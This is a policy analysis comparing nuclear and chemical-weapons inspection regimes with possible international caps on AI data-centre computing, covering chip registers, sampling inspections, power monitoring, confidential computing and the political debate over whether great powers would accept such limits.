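Suppose someone with 16 H100s wants a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. If they started now, training would take two years. If they waited a year for methods three times as efficient, training would take only about eight months, and they would finish about four months sooner. The run would also use about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which inspectors could approve under MIRI's draft.

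Extra inference can also replace some training. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that, with enough extra inference, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training may take only 10^24. The paper presents this hundredfold saving as a possibility, not a measured result. A saving that large would greatly weaken a rule that limited training but allowed unlimited inference, because developers could use inference to gain the capability that the forbidden training would have added.

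### Keeping the limits up to date

For ten years, the JCPOA allowed only IR-1 centrifuges for production, so the cap would not have needed revising when a better centrifuge appeared.

MIRI's draft applies the same approach to training methods. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and states must prohibit research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. If these rules worked, the limits would need little revision. But prohibited research would be harder to detect than the activities inspectors monitored in Iran. They could look for new centrifuges and test for enriched uranium, while a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a better training method. Scher and colleagues propose interviews, whistleblower protection and checks on where researchers work, and they accept that verifying such a ban would be complex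 and sensitive.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its list of chemicals to be revised, but the Novichok listing took effect about 27 months after the Salisbury attack. If the computation needed for a dangerous model fell by a factor of three each year, a limit that took as long to revise would be about 12 times too high when the change took effect. Even in the 180 days between formal notice and legal effect, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 1.7.

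MIRI's draft is designed to allow faster changes. When delay would pose a security risk, the head of its technical body can immediately change the training thresholds, the size at which a cluster is covered and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. At the usual estimate, the computation needed would fall by only about 9 per cent in 30 days, so this procedure is fast enough for ordinary progress. The head could also use it to respond to a sudden discovery, if the technical body heard about it.

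Lowering a site cap is probably a bigger difficulty than speed, because owners must remove or switch off chips they have already paid for, whereas lowering a training threshold only forbids future runs. At the usual estimate, a site that started at its cap would lose two-thirds of its permitted capacity every year. The United States or China could block each cut by withholding approval.

The JCPOA's limits on centrifuges were to loosen on agreed dates without a further decision. The drafters of an AI agreement could instead schedule a series of cuts to the site cap and require approval to skip one. A veto would then keep the cuts in place, although a state that found them too burdensome could still withdraw.

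## Which inspection practices could be used at AI sites

Inspectors would have to check that each AI site stayed within any agreed cap. They could already check most of the equipment with methods from nuclear and chemical inspections, but they could not yet reliably check what the chips were computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. The researchers deliberately assumed hard conditions, such as that distant sites can train a model together efficiently and that a treaty might cover secret military work.

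In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each complete layer could verify an agreement alone, so using several would protect against the failure of one. Governments could begin using whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence soonest. The chip features, taps and sensors need much more engineering work, and until then a determined state could probably get round them.

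*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, requiring research, or speculative. The ratings are based on the author's own reading of published work. The paper rates physical inspection as deployable now, but it rates most of the other mechanisms that a treaty would need among the least mature.

### Counting centrifuges and registering chips

The nearest AI equivalent to counting the centrifuges at Natanz would be checking the servers in a building against a chip register like the one in MIRI's draft. Cloud companies already record their hardware and its use so they can bill customers, but no international register exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates one as near-term.

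Krawec (2026) is less optimistic about a similar idea. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* assesses 24 IAEA tools, including the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant must submit. An AI version would list the chips, memory, network equipment and cooling systems at a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no organisation has the authority to demand such a list. The two ratings are compatible because engineers could build a register fairly soon, but governments would first have to create a body to run it.

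Inspectors also need to know that a chip is the one on the list, and a printed serial number can't prove this because anyone can copy it. An H100 contains a secret digital key, so an inspector can send the chip a random number to sign with the key and then check the signature against the manufacturer's records. Harack and colleagues caution that researchers still doubt how well such keys resist theft. They also mention adhesive glitter as a much simpler option for registers that inspectors update only on visits. An inspector sticks it across a joint and photographs the random pattern. Removing the chip breaks the pattern, which is extremely hard to recreate.

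Even a correctly identified chip could contain hidden changes. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to examine them all without destroying the chip. Inspectors could run a speed test, but a dishonest manufacturer might have designed the chip to run slowly during tests.

### A sample check of 6,250 servers

Inspectors would not have to open every server. Suppose a site declares 6,250 servers with eight chips each, 50,000 chips in all, and the operator has put a faster chip than declared in 5 per cent of the servers, or about 312. If inspectors choose 59 servers at random, their chance of finding at least one of the 312 is:

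1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95 per cent

Each randomly chosen server has a 95 per cent chance of being compliant, and the operator avoids detection only if all 59 are. The sample is less than 1 per cent of the site's servers. If each check took 20 minutes, one team would need about 20 hours, compared with about 2,100 hours to check every server.

The fewer servers have been altered, the more inspectors need to check to find one. They would have to check about 300 if 1 per cent of the servers had faster chips, and about 2,450 if only six did. But a few faster chips would add little to the site's capacity. Even if 5 per cent of the servers had chips running at twice the declared speed, total capacity would rise by only 5 per cent. Sampling therefore suits a site cap, where inspectors mainly need to know whether the total is far above the limit.

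The sample can stay at 59 for a larger site if inspectors still look for a 5 per cent share. But at a site ten times as large, 5 per cent means ten times as many of the faster chips. To find the same 312 servers among 62,500, inspectors would have to check about 600. The IAEA has a similar difficulty at large enrichment plants.

The calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict which servers will be checked or swap servers beforehand, and that inspectors always recognise a faster chip. If inspectors missed the faster chips in one altered server out of five, their chance of success would fall to about 91 per cent. A site with faster chips in 5 per cent of its servers would pass this check only about one time in 20, but a clean result does not make it 95 per cent certain that the operator is honest.

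Inspectors choose the 59 servers from the operator's list, so they would miss any servers in an undeclared room even if they checked all 6,250 on it. To find such a room, they would have to compare the building with its plans, follow the power and network cables, and look for unexplained electricity use. At roughly one megawatt per 1,000 H100s, a hidden room with 1,000 chips would add only about 2 per cent to the site's power use, which inspectors could mistake for normal variation.

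Inspecting one AI site would not reveal a second site in another city. To find one, inspectors would need records of how many chips manufacturers have made and where those chips went, along with satellite images or intelligence.

### Seals and cameras on idle chips

The seals and cameras that inspectors used on Iran's stored centrifuges would also work on crates of AI chips in a warehouse. Harack and colleagues also suggest infrared cameras, microphones and vibration sensors, which could detect tampering without recording what the hardware computes. Most methods of detecting tampering would not weaken the operator's own security, so operators would have little reason to refuse them.

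An operator might also switch chips off but leave them in their racks, as MIRI's draft would sometimes require. Inspectors could use ordinary technology to seal the disconnected power cables and meter the rack to confirm that it draws no power. Switched-off chips need closer watching than chips in storage because the operator could restart them within minutes.

Remote checks work better on chips that are running. A monitored chip could respond to a coded message every few seconds to prove it was still the same chip. A chip without power cannot respond, and one that stops responding may have broken, so inspectors would still need seals or visits.

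Chips are much easier to smuggle out of a building than centrifuges, because a person can carry one in a bag. Cameras would have to cover the exits as well as the storeroom, and should send their pictures to inspectors immediately, since Iran withheld sixteen months of recordings. Even then, a government that expelled the inspectors could turn the chips back on. Restarting them would take longer if the agreement had required the government to store the network switches and power supplies in another country.

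### Measuring what the chips do

Inspectors at a data centre would have to combine information about power, network traffic and the jobs that the chips run, because no single instrument can detect forbidden training the way an online monitor could detect enrichment above the limit at Natanz.

Data centres already measure their power use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as deployable now for detecting large-scale computing. However, it notes that no published study has measured how often inspectors would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, for AI training.

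Baker and colleagues propose using power readings to check an operator's declarations. The operator would list the jobs its chips have run, and inspectors would calculate how much time and energy those jobs should have taken. They would suspect hidden work if the declared jobs seemed unnecessarily slow, the chips used more power than the jobs needed, or the pattern of readings looked wrong. Inspectors could also repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on their own chips and compare the results. Researchers have found ways to fake the evidence for this second check and do not yet have reliable defences against all of them.

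Small measurement errors could hide a great deal of computing:

hidden FLOP = number of chips × FLOP a second per chip × seconds × measurement error

Suppose inspectors can account for a site's computing to within 5 per cent. If each chip delivers 10^15 FLOP a second, as in the breakout estimates, an operator with 50,000 chips could hide about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. That is more than six times the size at which MIRI's draft prohibits training runs. With about 7,700 chips, the operator could hide only about 10^24 FLOP. A site cap would therefore make such accounting more useful, just as the cap at Natanz made it easier to account for uranium. But the operator could still hide the same amount again the next month.

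Network taps would give more detail by copying a random sample of the data passing between servers, so that inspectors could check whether the traffic fitted the declared jobs. Some taps could work with existing servers, but engineers would have to redesign equipment that is often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip to see all the traffic between individual chips. The operator would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key.

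Harack and colleagues think that engineers might need as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips. Baker and colleagues point out that one sensor or tap per chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Several months seems plausible for a few sites but optimistic for the whole industry.

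Software can also classify jobs by their use of power, memory and networks. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms if violations were rare. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were forbidden, and the software correctly classified 95 per cent of both forbidden and permitted jobs, it would catch nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flag about 50 permitted ones.

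A tamper-resistant counter inside each chip would be the closest equivalent to the enrichment monitor, because it would record how much computing the chip had done. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but they are designed for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's basic control software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that developing a secure version would take 18 months to four years, and that getting it into enough chips would take four more years.

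Existing chip security features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's relevant security technologies came to light in 2024. If a weakness were in the hardware itself, the only fix might be to replace the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Tracking rotors, chips and memory

Monitoring the factories that make advanced chips is the nearest equivalent to monitoring Iran's rotor production. Fewer than two dozen existed in 2023, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced designs. A secret factory would be far harder to build than a secret centrifuge workshop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the monitoring of new factories as deployable now and full control of production as near-term.

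Inspectors could also estimate the number of chips from memory supplies. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. If manufacturers had supplied 8 million gigabytes for H100s, enough for 100,000 chips, but the register listed only 90,000, inspectors would ask where the remaining memory had gone. The count would be approximate because other chips carry different amounts and manufacturers keep some memory as spares. Governments would also have to persuade the memory companies to open their records.

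Neither method would find chips that left the factory before monitoring began. Rotor monitoring in Iran had the same weakness, but the number of AI chips already in use makes the problem much larger. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, but accept that existing chips would be a challenge. If inspectors traced 99 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, about 200,000 would still be untraced, enough for two sites of 100,000 chips each.

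Some video game processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, which creates a further gap. An agreement would have to include them, limit their AI performance or leave some computing uncontrolled.

Production monitoring would also become harder if more countries learned to make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that the industry might no longer be concentrated enough for such monitoring by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or about 2036 on optimistic ones.

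### Approving purchases and transfers

The closest working equivalent to the JCPOA's procurement channel is US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to some countries. Officials and researchers can also check customs records for unusual shipments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes both as deployable now, although some buyers evade the controls by ordering through third countries.

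The American controls apply to sales and do not show where a chip goes after delivery. Neither these controls nor the transfer approvals in MIRI's draft would stop someone from renting chips in an approved data centre. To prevent that, cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities. They would also have to share information, because a customer could divide a large job among several companies.

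Inspectors could partly check a chip's location from a distance. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a trusted computer within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. An operator can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen trusted computers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. It rates the software version as near-term.

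This check suits export controls better than site caps. Each millisecond of delay corresponds to 150 kilometres, so the check could often show which country a chip was in but not which building. It also fails if the chip is offline, or if someone has copied the chip's secret key to a device near the trusted computer.

### Visiting a site without learning its secrets

Inspectors could already make short-notice visits to data centres, as they do to centrifuge halls. Harack and colleagues consider it very unlikely that someone walking through a data centre would see anything highly sensitive. Inspectors would see the layout, the equipment and the cables, which they need to check anyway. Hosts could escort them, cover screens and bar them from bringing electronic devices.

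Inspectors could not tell from a visit what the chips were computing, and an operator could change the software before they arrived. To check a training run, inspectors would need information about its code, data and weights, which are the company's most valuable secrets. An AI company cannot separate its secrets from the evidence as easily as Brazil could at Resende, where it could hide the centrifuge bearings and leave the pipes visible.

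Baker and colleagues suggest testing the company's files on a small group of trusted computers, which the inspectors would supply and operate. The host would control the surrounding room, block radio signals, search people as they left and limit how much information came out. A test could return a single word, such as "pass" or "fail".

Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. While a job runs at the company's own site, monitoring devices calculate a short code from the data and send it to the inspectors. Changing the data would change the code, but the inspectors cannot work out the data from the code. Later, the company takes the data to the neutral centre, where a computer calculates the code again. If the codes match, the company has supplied the genuine data. The computer then runs the agreed tests, and only the results leave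 the building.

Parts of this system already exist. Recent AI chips can run a program while hiding the data from the machine's owner, a feature called confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to test AI models confidentially in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The proposal would need the same protection to work for thousands of chips at once and withstand attacks by a hostile government. Harack and colleagues report that experts do not believe any civilian AI data centre can yet resist a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities.

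Monitoring can also leak secrets. A meter that reads a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal some of the data inside the chip, whereas measuring total power use over longer periods does not carry the same risk. The two sides would have to agree on where to put each instrument and how often it could take a reading.

Inspectors could weigh Iran's enriched uranium, but they have no good way to count the copies of a finished model. Harack and colleagues suggest that a new model could leave the training site locked with two keys, one held by the company and the other by the inspectors, who would release theirs only after the model had passed its checks. This might stop the company from using a forbidden model, but it would not help with models that already exist.

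### Facility agreements and site plans

An AI agreement could require a plan for each data centre, similar to the facility agreements under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each plan could cover the building's layout, the servers in each room, the power and network connections, the camera positions and the rules for protecting secrets. The plans need no new technology, so negotiators could write them now. The agreement could also bar a new site from opening without a plan, as the Convention does.

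The Convention's requirement of 180 days' notice for changes would be far too slow for a data centre, where chips often fail. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the whole site thoroughly at the start, then return to inspect replaced equipment and make random visits. The JCPOA's rule for broken centrifuges could also work with a small change. An operator could immediately replace a failed chip with one of the same model and keep the old chip in a sealed cabinet until the next inspection.

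A government may not want to reveal where its military keeps AI chips. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment where possible. For military chips, they suggest sealed containers with instruments that monitor the contents without revealing the location. That could help verify a rule on what the chips compute, but it would undermine a site cap, because inspectors could not tell whether ten containers were at ten sites or all at one.

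### Vessel sizes and network links

Inspectors can check equipment limits, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit on reaction vessels, even when nothing is running. They could check a limit on the links between groups of chips by examining the cables and switches, as long as that hardware was too slow to exceed the limit. If software imposed the limit, an operator could remove it after the visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates limits on outside network equipment as near-term and limits built into chips as speculative. It describes one proposal to limit chips to less than one gigabyte a second when communicating outside an approved group.

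No published analysis shows which connection speed limit would prevent the largest training runs while allowing other legitimate computing, and the answer is changing. Companies have trained models with 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. During the training of one, INTELLECT-1, groups of chips exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

A trillion model weights, stored at two bytes each, take up 2,000 gigabytes. Sending them once at one gigabyte a second would take about 33 minutes, so a training run that exchanged results every 38 minutes might still be possible. INTELLECT-1 was much smaller, and researchers do not know how well the method works for the largest models. A limit on links would still make training slower and less convenient, but drafters should not rely on it the way they could rely on the 100-litre vessel.

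### Disputed access and hidden sites

Defenders of the JCPOA's 24-day procedure for disputed access argued that inspectors would still find traces of uranium after the delay. Computing leaves no similar residue, and an operator could remove the chips and erase the records in much less than 24 days. Inspectors might be able to tell from the power cables and cooling equipment that a data centre had been there, but not what it had computed.

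MIRI's draft would allow 24 hours, which is better but still enough time to erase files. Inspectors would so need evidence from before the dispute, such as codes that monitoring devices had already sent them. An undeclared site would have no such devices. Challenge inspections could still find undeclared chips, but Harack and colleagues warn that a government could abuse them to look at places unrelated to the agreement.

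Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors escalate gradually when the evidence is unclear. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate a particular question, and then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown. A shutdown would keep a forbidden training run from finishing during the dispute.

Inspectors also need to know which building to ask about. A large secret data centre needs so much electricity that information about the power grid might reveal it, although governments treat detailed grid maps as sensitive. Employees could report violations, or inspectors could interview them and look for contradictions. These methods need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A government could also keep the few people who know away from inspectors.

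Public information is the easiest place to start. An IAEA database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts then review them by country. Krawec rates a similar database for AI as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting by AI companies, which already publish some information about their models but choose what to include. Both practices could help inspectors decide where to look, though neither would prove that a site was within its cap.

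### The practices sorted by readiness

In the table, "usable now" means the methods and equipment exist, although governments would still need to agree to the inspections and create a body to run them.

| Readiness | Older practice | Nearest AI equivalent | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Counting centrifuges | Counting servers and opening a random sample | Undeclared rooms and other sites |
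| Usable now | Seals and cameras on stored centrifuges | The same on stored or switched-off chips | Chips that were never declared |
| Usable now | Short-notice visits to centrifuge halls | Escorted visits to data centres | What the chips compute |
| Usable now | CWC facility agreements | A plan for each data centre | Changes to software, and undeclared sites |
| Usable now | Procurement channel | Export licences and customs records | Smuggling, rented chips and use after delivery |
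| Usable now | Challenge inspections | Short-notice visits to suspected data centres | Past computing, if the operator has erased the records |
| Needs development | Inventory and monitoring of rotors | An international chip register and tracking of chip and memory production | Chips made before tracking began |
| Needs development | Online enrichment monitor | Combined measures of power, network traffic and workload | Disguised jobs and computing within the margin of error |
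| Needs development | Managed access to protect secrets | Tests on trusted computers that release only the result | Data that the operator never submits |
| Needs development | Limits on vessel size | Physical limits on network links | Training methods that need little communication |
| No good equivalent | Wiping surfaces for traces of uranium | None, because computing leaves no similar residue | Past computing at undeclared sites |
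| No good equivalent | Weighing the stock of enriched uranium | None for existing models, because anyone with the file can copy it | The number and location of copies |

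## The dispute over whether such limits suit AI

Inspectors could count the chips at an AI site long before they could reliably tell what the chips were computing. Writers on arms control disagree about how useful such a count would be and whether powerful states would ever agree to one.

### How hard verification would be

Baker (2023) made an early and fairly hopeful comparison with nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He reviewed agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Soviet arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. The strongest inspection system for each type of agreement had no known major failure, though none had faced more than a few serious attempts to cheat. Weaker earlier systems did fail. Iraq nearly built a bomb when IAEA inspectors still concentrated on declared facilities.

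Baker then considered reasons states might refuse AI inspections, including the fear of leaked secrets, the cost and the lack of precedent. He argued that preparation could reduce each problem to a size governments had already managed in the nuclear case. Engineers would need secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. Governments would need to start with an incomplete inspection system they could extend quickly once they had the political will. Nuclear inspections grew this way. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

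Baker's argument covered only training on large numbers of specialised chips, and it relied on security features built into the chips. By 2025 he and his co-authors were proposing six layers of verification, and chip features were only one of them. The later plan is more robust, but its technical layers still need much of the preparation he had called for in 2023. A site cap that inspectors checked by counting servers could be the kind of incomplete first system he had in mind.

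Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts that better instruments alone will bring governments closer to agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) recalls the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspection.

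Daley expects a feedback loop in AI talks. A government fears that inspection data will reveal its secrets, so it restricts the data. The other side is then less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose more secrets. Better AI could speed up the loop, because software that can detect a forbidden training run can also work out a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records, including those collected years earlier.

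Daley therefore examines a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both could go on developing AI. He accepts that this is weaker than a cap, but thinks it would still reduce the risk of surprise. He thinks it is most plausible when neither government is confident that a temporary lead would last, because a government that expected a decisive lead would have no reason to warn the other.

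The loop is a more serious problem for rules about what chips compute than for a site cap, because counting servers reveals little about how a company trains its models. But the count shows how much computing a state could mobilise in a crisis, which Daley includes among the secrets a government would want to protect. His own proposal also has a timing problem. He writes that if inspectors discover an undeclared run only after the operator has finished it and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning". At a very large site, some forbidden runs would take only hours.

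### Counting a general-purpose technology

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July 2026 by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. The same model could write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help to design a protein, and an inspector's inventory would not change. In their view, states are competing over chips, factories, electricity and engineers, and arms control was never designed for that kind of competition.

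Dodge and Hochberg argue on political grounds that American law would make American companies obey an agreement, while China's leaders would let Chinese companies ignore it. They also argue that a slowdown would help China catch up, since it is behind. They would rather deny China the chips, software, cloud access and expertise it needs. According to a closing note, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing the category-error argument, based on a conversation with one of the authors, and the authors edited it.

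The point about the inventory is correct, but it applies to centrifuges too. The same IR-1s can make reactor fuel or weapons material, which was a good reason to limit their number. A cap on quantity is most useful when inspectors cannot tell peaceful equipment from dangerous equipment. But it also restricts peaceful use, and that harm would be far greater for AI.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on knowing where chips are. They admit that current controls do not block all access to restricted chips. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities trying to rent restricted chips through cloud services. Officials who want to stop this need much of the tracking that an inspector would need. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*,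 reject the premise that AI cannot be verified and argue that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how companies develop and release frontier models.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI is harder to keep from other countries than nuclear weapons are. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which few countries can get. Chips are the nearest AI equivalent, but smugglers already move them in large numbers, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. The commentary recommends focusing on standards instead, through bodies like the one that sets rules for civil aviation.

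Brundage thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of advanced chips and depends on ASML for its machines, whereas nine states have nuclear weapons. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because concentrated production makes new chips easy to count today, while the concern in AI Frontiers is how long that concentration will last and where the chips go after they are sold.

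A more important point for setting a cap, also from AI Frontiers, is that a country's first nuclear weapon, even a crude one, changes its position at once, while the value of AI rises gradually. The negotiators at Vienna could work back from one bomb's worth of uranium to 5,060 centrifuges. Without a similar threshold for AI, drafters would have to choose a number they could defend only loosely, and every company just above it would object. The commentary allows that superintelligence might create such a threshold, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

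Brundage supports an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. He thinks it would work best where governments' interests coincide, and hardly any government wants AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easy to build. An agency with access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality could check that everyone meets a common minimum standard. But it could not resolve conflicts between governments' interests. He points out that few people doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, and Iran was bombed anyway. He does find it plausible that the JCPOA would have prevented the crisis if it had survived.

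He also expects monitoring to get harder as it extends to smaller data centres. Inspectors might easily follow the ten largest, but would find the top hundred much harder and the top thousand harder still. A low site cap would make monitoring more difficult by creating more small sites.

### Would two superpowers accept a limit on sites?

The JCPOA is a poor guide to what the United States or China would accept, because it limited a much weaker state, Iran, in return for sanctions relief. Neither the United States nor China is under comparable pressure. Even with Iran, the limits began to break down after the United States withdrew.

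The best precedent to cite in reply is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to limit defences against each other's nuclear missiles. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, it might feel safe to strike first, and the other would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. The treaty allowed each side two defended areas with up to 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. Each country could then have only 100 interceptors in total, so the site limit was also a national limit, much as it later was at Natanz.

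The United States and the Soviet Union each accepted their first arms limits because the other accepted the same ones. Neither had to offer sanctions relief or anything similar. They had no inspectors on the ground and, as Baker notes, relied largely on satellite images to check compliance.

Dodge and Hochberg describe the Soviet record of complying with arms control agreements as extremely poor, whereas Baker reports a widely held view that both sides mostly complied. The best-known violation of the ABM Treaty partly supports each view. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989, when it agreed to dismantle the radar.

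The one-site limit ended in 2002, when the United States openly withdrew from the treaty to build wider missile defences. It had lasted about a quarter of a century, far longer than the limits on Iran, which also ended with an open American withdrawal.

The ABM Treaty shows that great powers can accept limits on sites, but it covered interceptors, which had no civilian use, and launchers and radars, which satellites could see. The larger difference from AI is that both signatories had given up hope of a decisive advantage in missile defence. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and vulnerable, whereas a race for AI might end in a lasting monopoly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI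 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that believes its rival is that far behind has little reason to accept the same cap.

A cap on sites in the United States and China would not cover the computing that China rents abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing by renting overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The countries hosting those data centres would have to join the cap too, and anyone holding smuggled chips would have a reason not to declare them.

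### The demand for AI computing

The Chemical Weapons Convention could confine nerve agents to small laboratories partly because there is almost no market for them. AI computing, by contrast, has a very large market. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites analysts who expect capital spending by the largest cloud companies to pass a trillion dollars by 2027.

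A cap would affect some of that investment directly. Suppose a company had 100,000 H100s in one building, at about $30,000 each, and a new agreement allowed 10,000. The company would have to move or switch off chips that had cost $2.7 billion. No owner of a Schedule 1 laboratory ever faced a loss on that scale, and companies facing one would lobby hard against the agreement.

The reply is that the company could keep every chip by spreading them over ten sites. How much of a burden this would be depends on what the chips do. Brookings notes that inference works better close to users, who are waiting for an answer, so providers already have a reason to spread it out. Training gains much less from being near users, so a site cap would most burden very large training runs, which most of the draft agreements try to restrict.

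It is less clear how much of the market a cap would spare. The International Energy Agency reported in 2026 that AI's energy use had shifted decisively from training to inference. An earlier report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear because developers may respond to higher demand by training larger models.

Spreading chips out also means finding more places that will accept them. Brookings reports that some American counties have already stopped new data centres, and bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing in some states with support from both parties. A company that could no longer expand one site might need permission from ten communities instead. This opposition shows that voters will support limits on data centres, but for reasons such as electricity prices and water use. A moratorium stops construction but does not limit how much computing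 an existing building may hold.

The commercial objection rules out any limit as strict as the one-facility rule, but it is much weaker against a cap so high that only a few sites would exceed it.

### Data centres as targets

Iran has argued that inspections would help attackers find its uranium. Data centre owners could make a similar argument, and they can now cite real attacks. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East. Brookings reports that the strikes damaged the buildings, interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

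An attacker can put a large site out of action by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators, without destroying the chips. Owners can build underground or pay for air defence, but Brookings warns that these measures are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

Iran had located the Amazon sites without the help of any arms-control agreement. Large data centres are hard to hide, so declaring them would reveal little about where they are. Governments have also disclosed the locations of more sensitive sites. Baker notes that nearly all states report where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

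The objection is stronger for small and military sites. The register in MIRI's draft would list clusters that few attackers could find on their own, and the number of chips in each. Confidentiality rules like the OPCW's would reduce the risk of a leak, but the rival government most likely to attack might also be a party to the agreement, with its own inspectors.

A site cap would make each target less valuable. Brookings considers the concentration of value in a single facility one of the distinctive risks of AI infrastructure. A country with its chips in 50 places would lose less in one strike than a country with its chips in five, but it would also have 50 places to defend. Consolidating chips to make inspection easier would have the opposite effects.

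Negotiators could add a promise not to attack declared sites. India and Pakistan have such an agreement for nuclear installations and exchange lists of them every January, so declaring a site helps protect it. But Iran's declared plants were under IAEA safeguards when Israel and the United States bombed them. A government would have to judge whether its rival would act more like India and Pakistan or more like Israel and the United States.

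### Where governments and companies stood in December 2026

None of the agreements and talks under way in early December 2026 included a site cap in its published terms.

The White House accord is a voluntary arrangement between the Trump administration and six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they agreed to have minimum internal controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and they will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. None of the milestones concerns how much computing capacity a company has or where that capacity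 is located.

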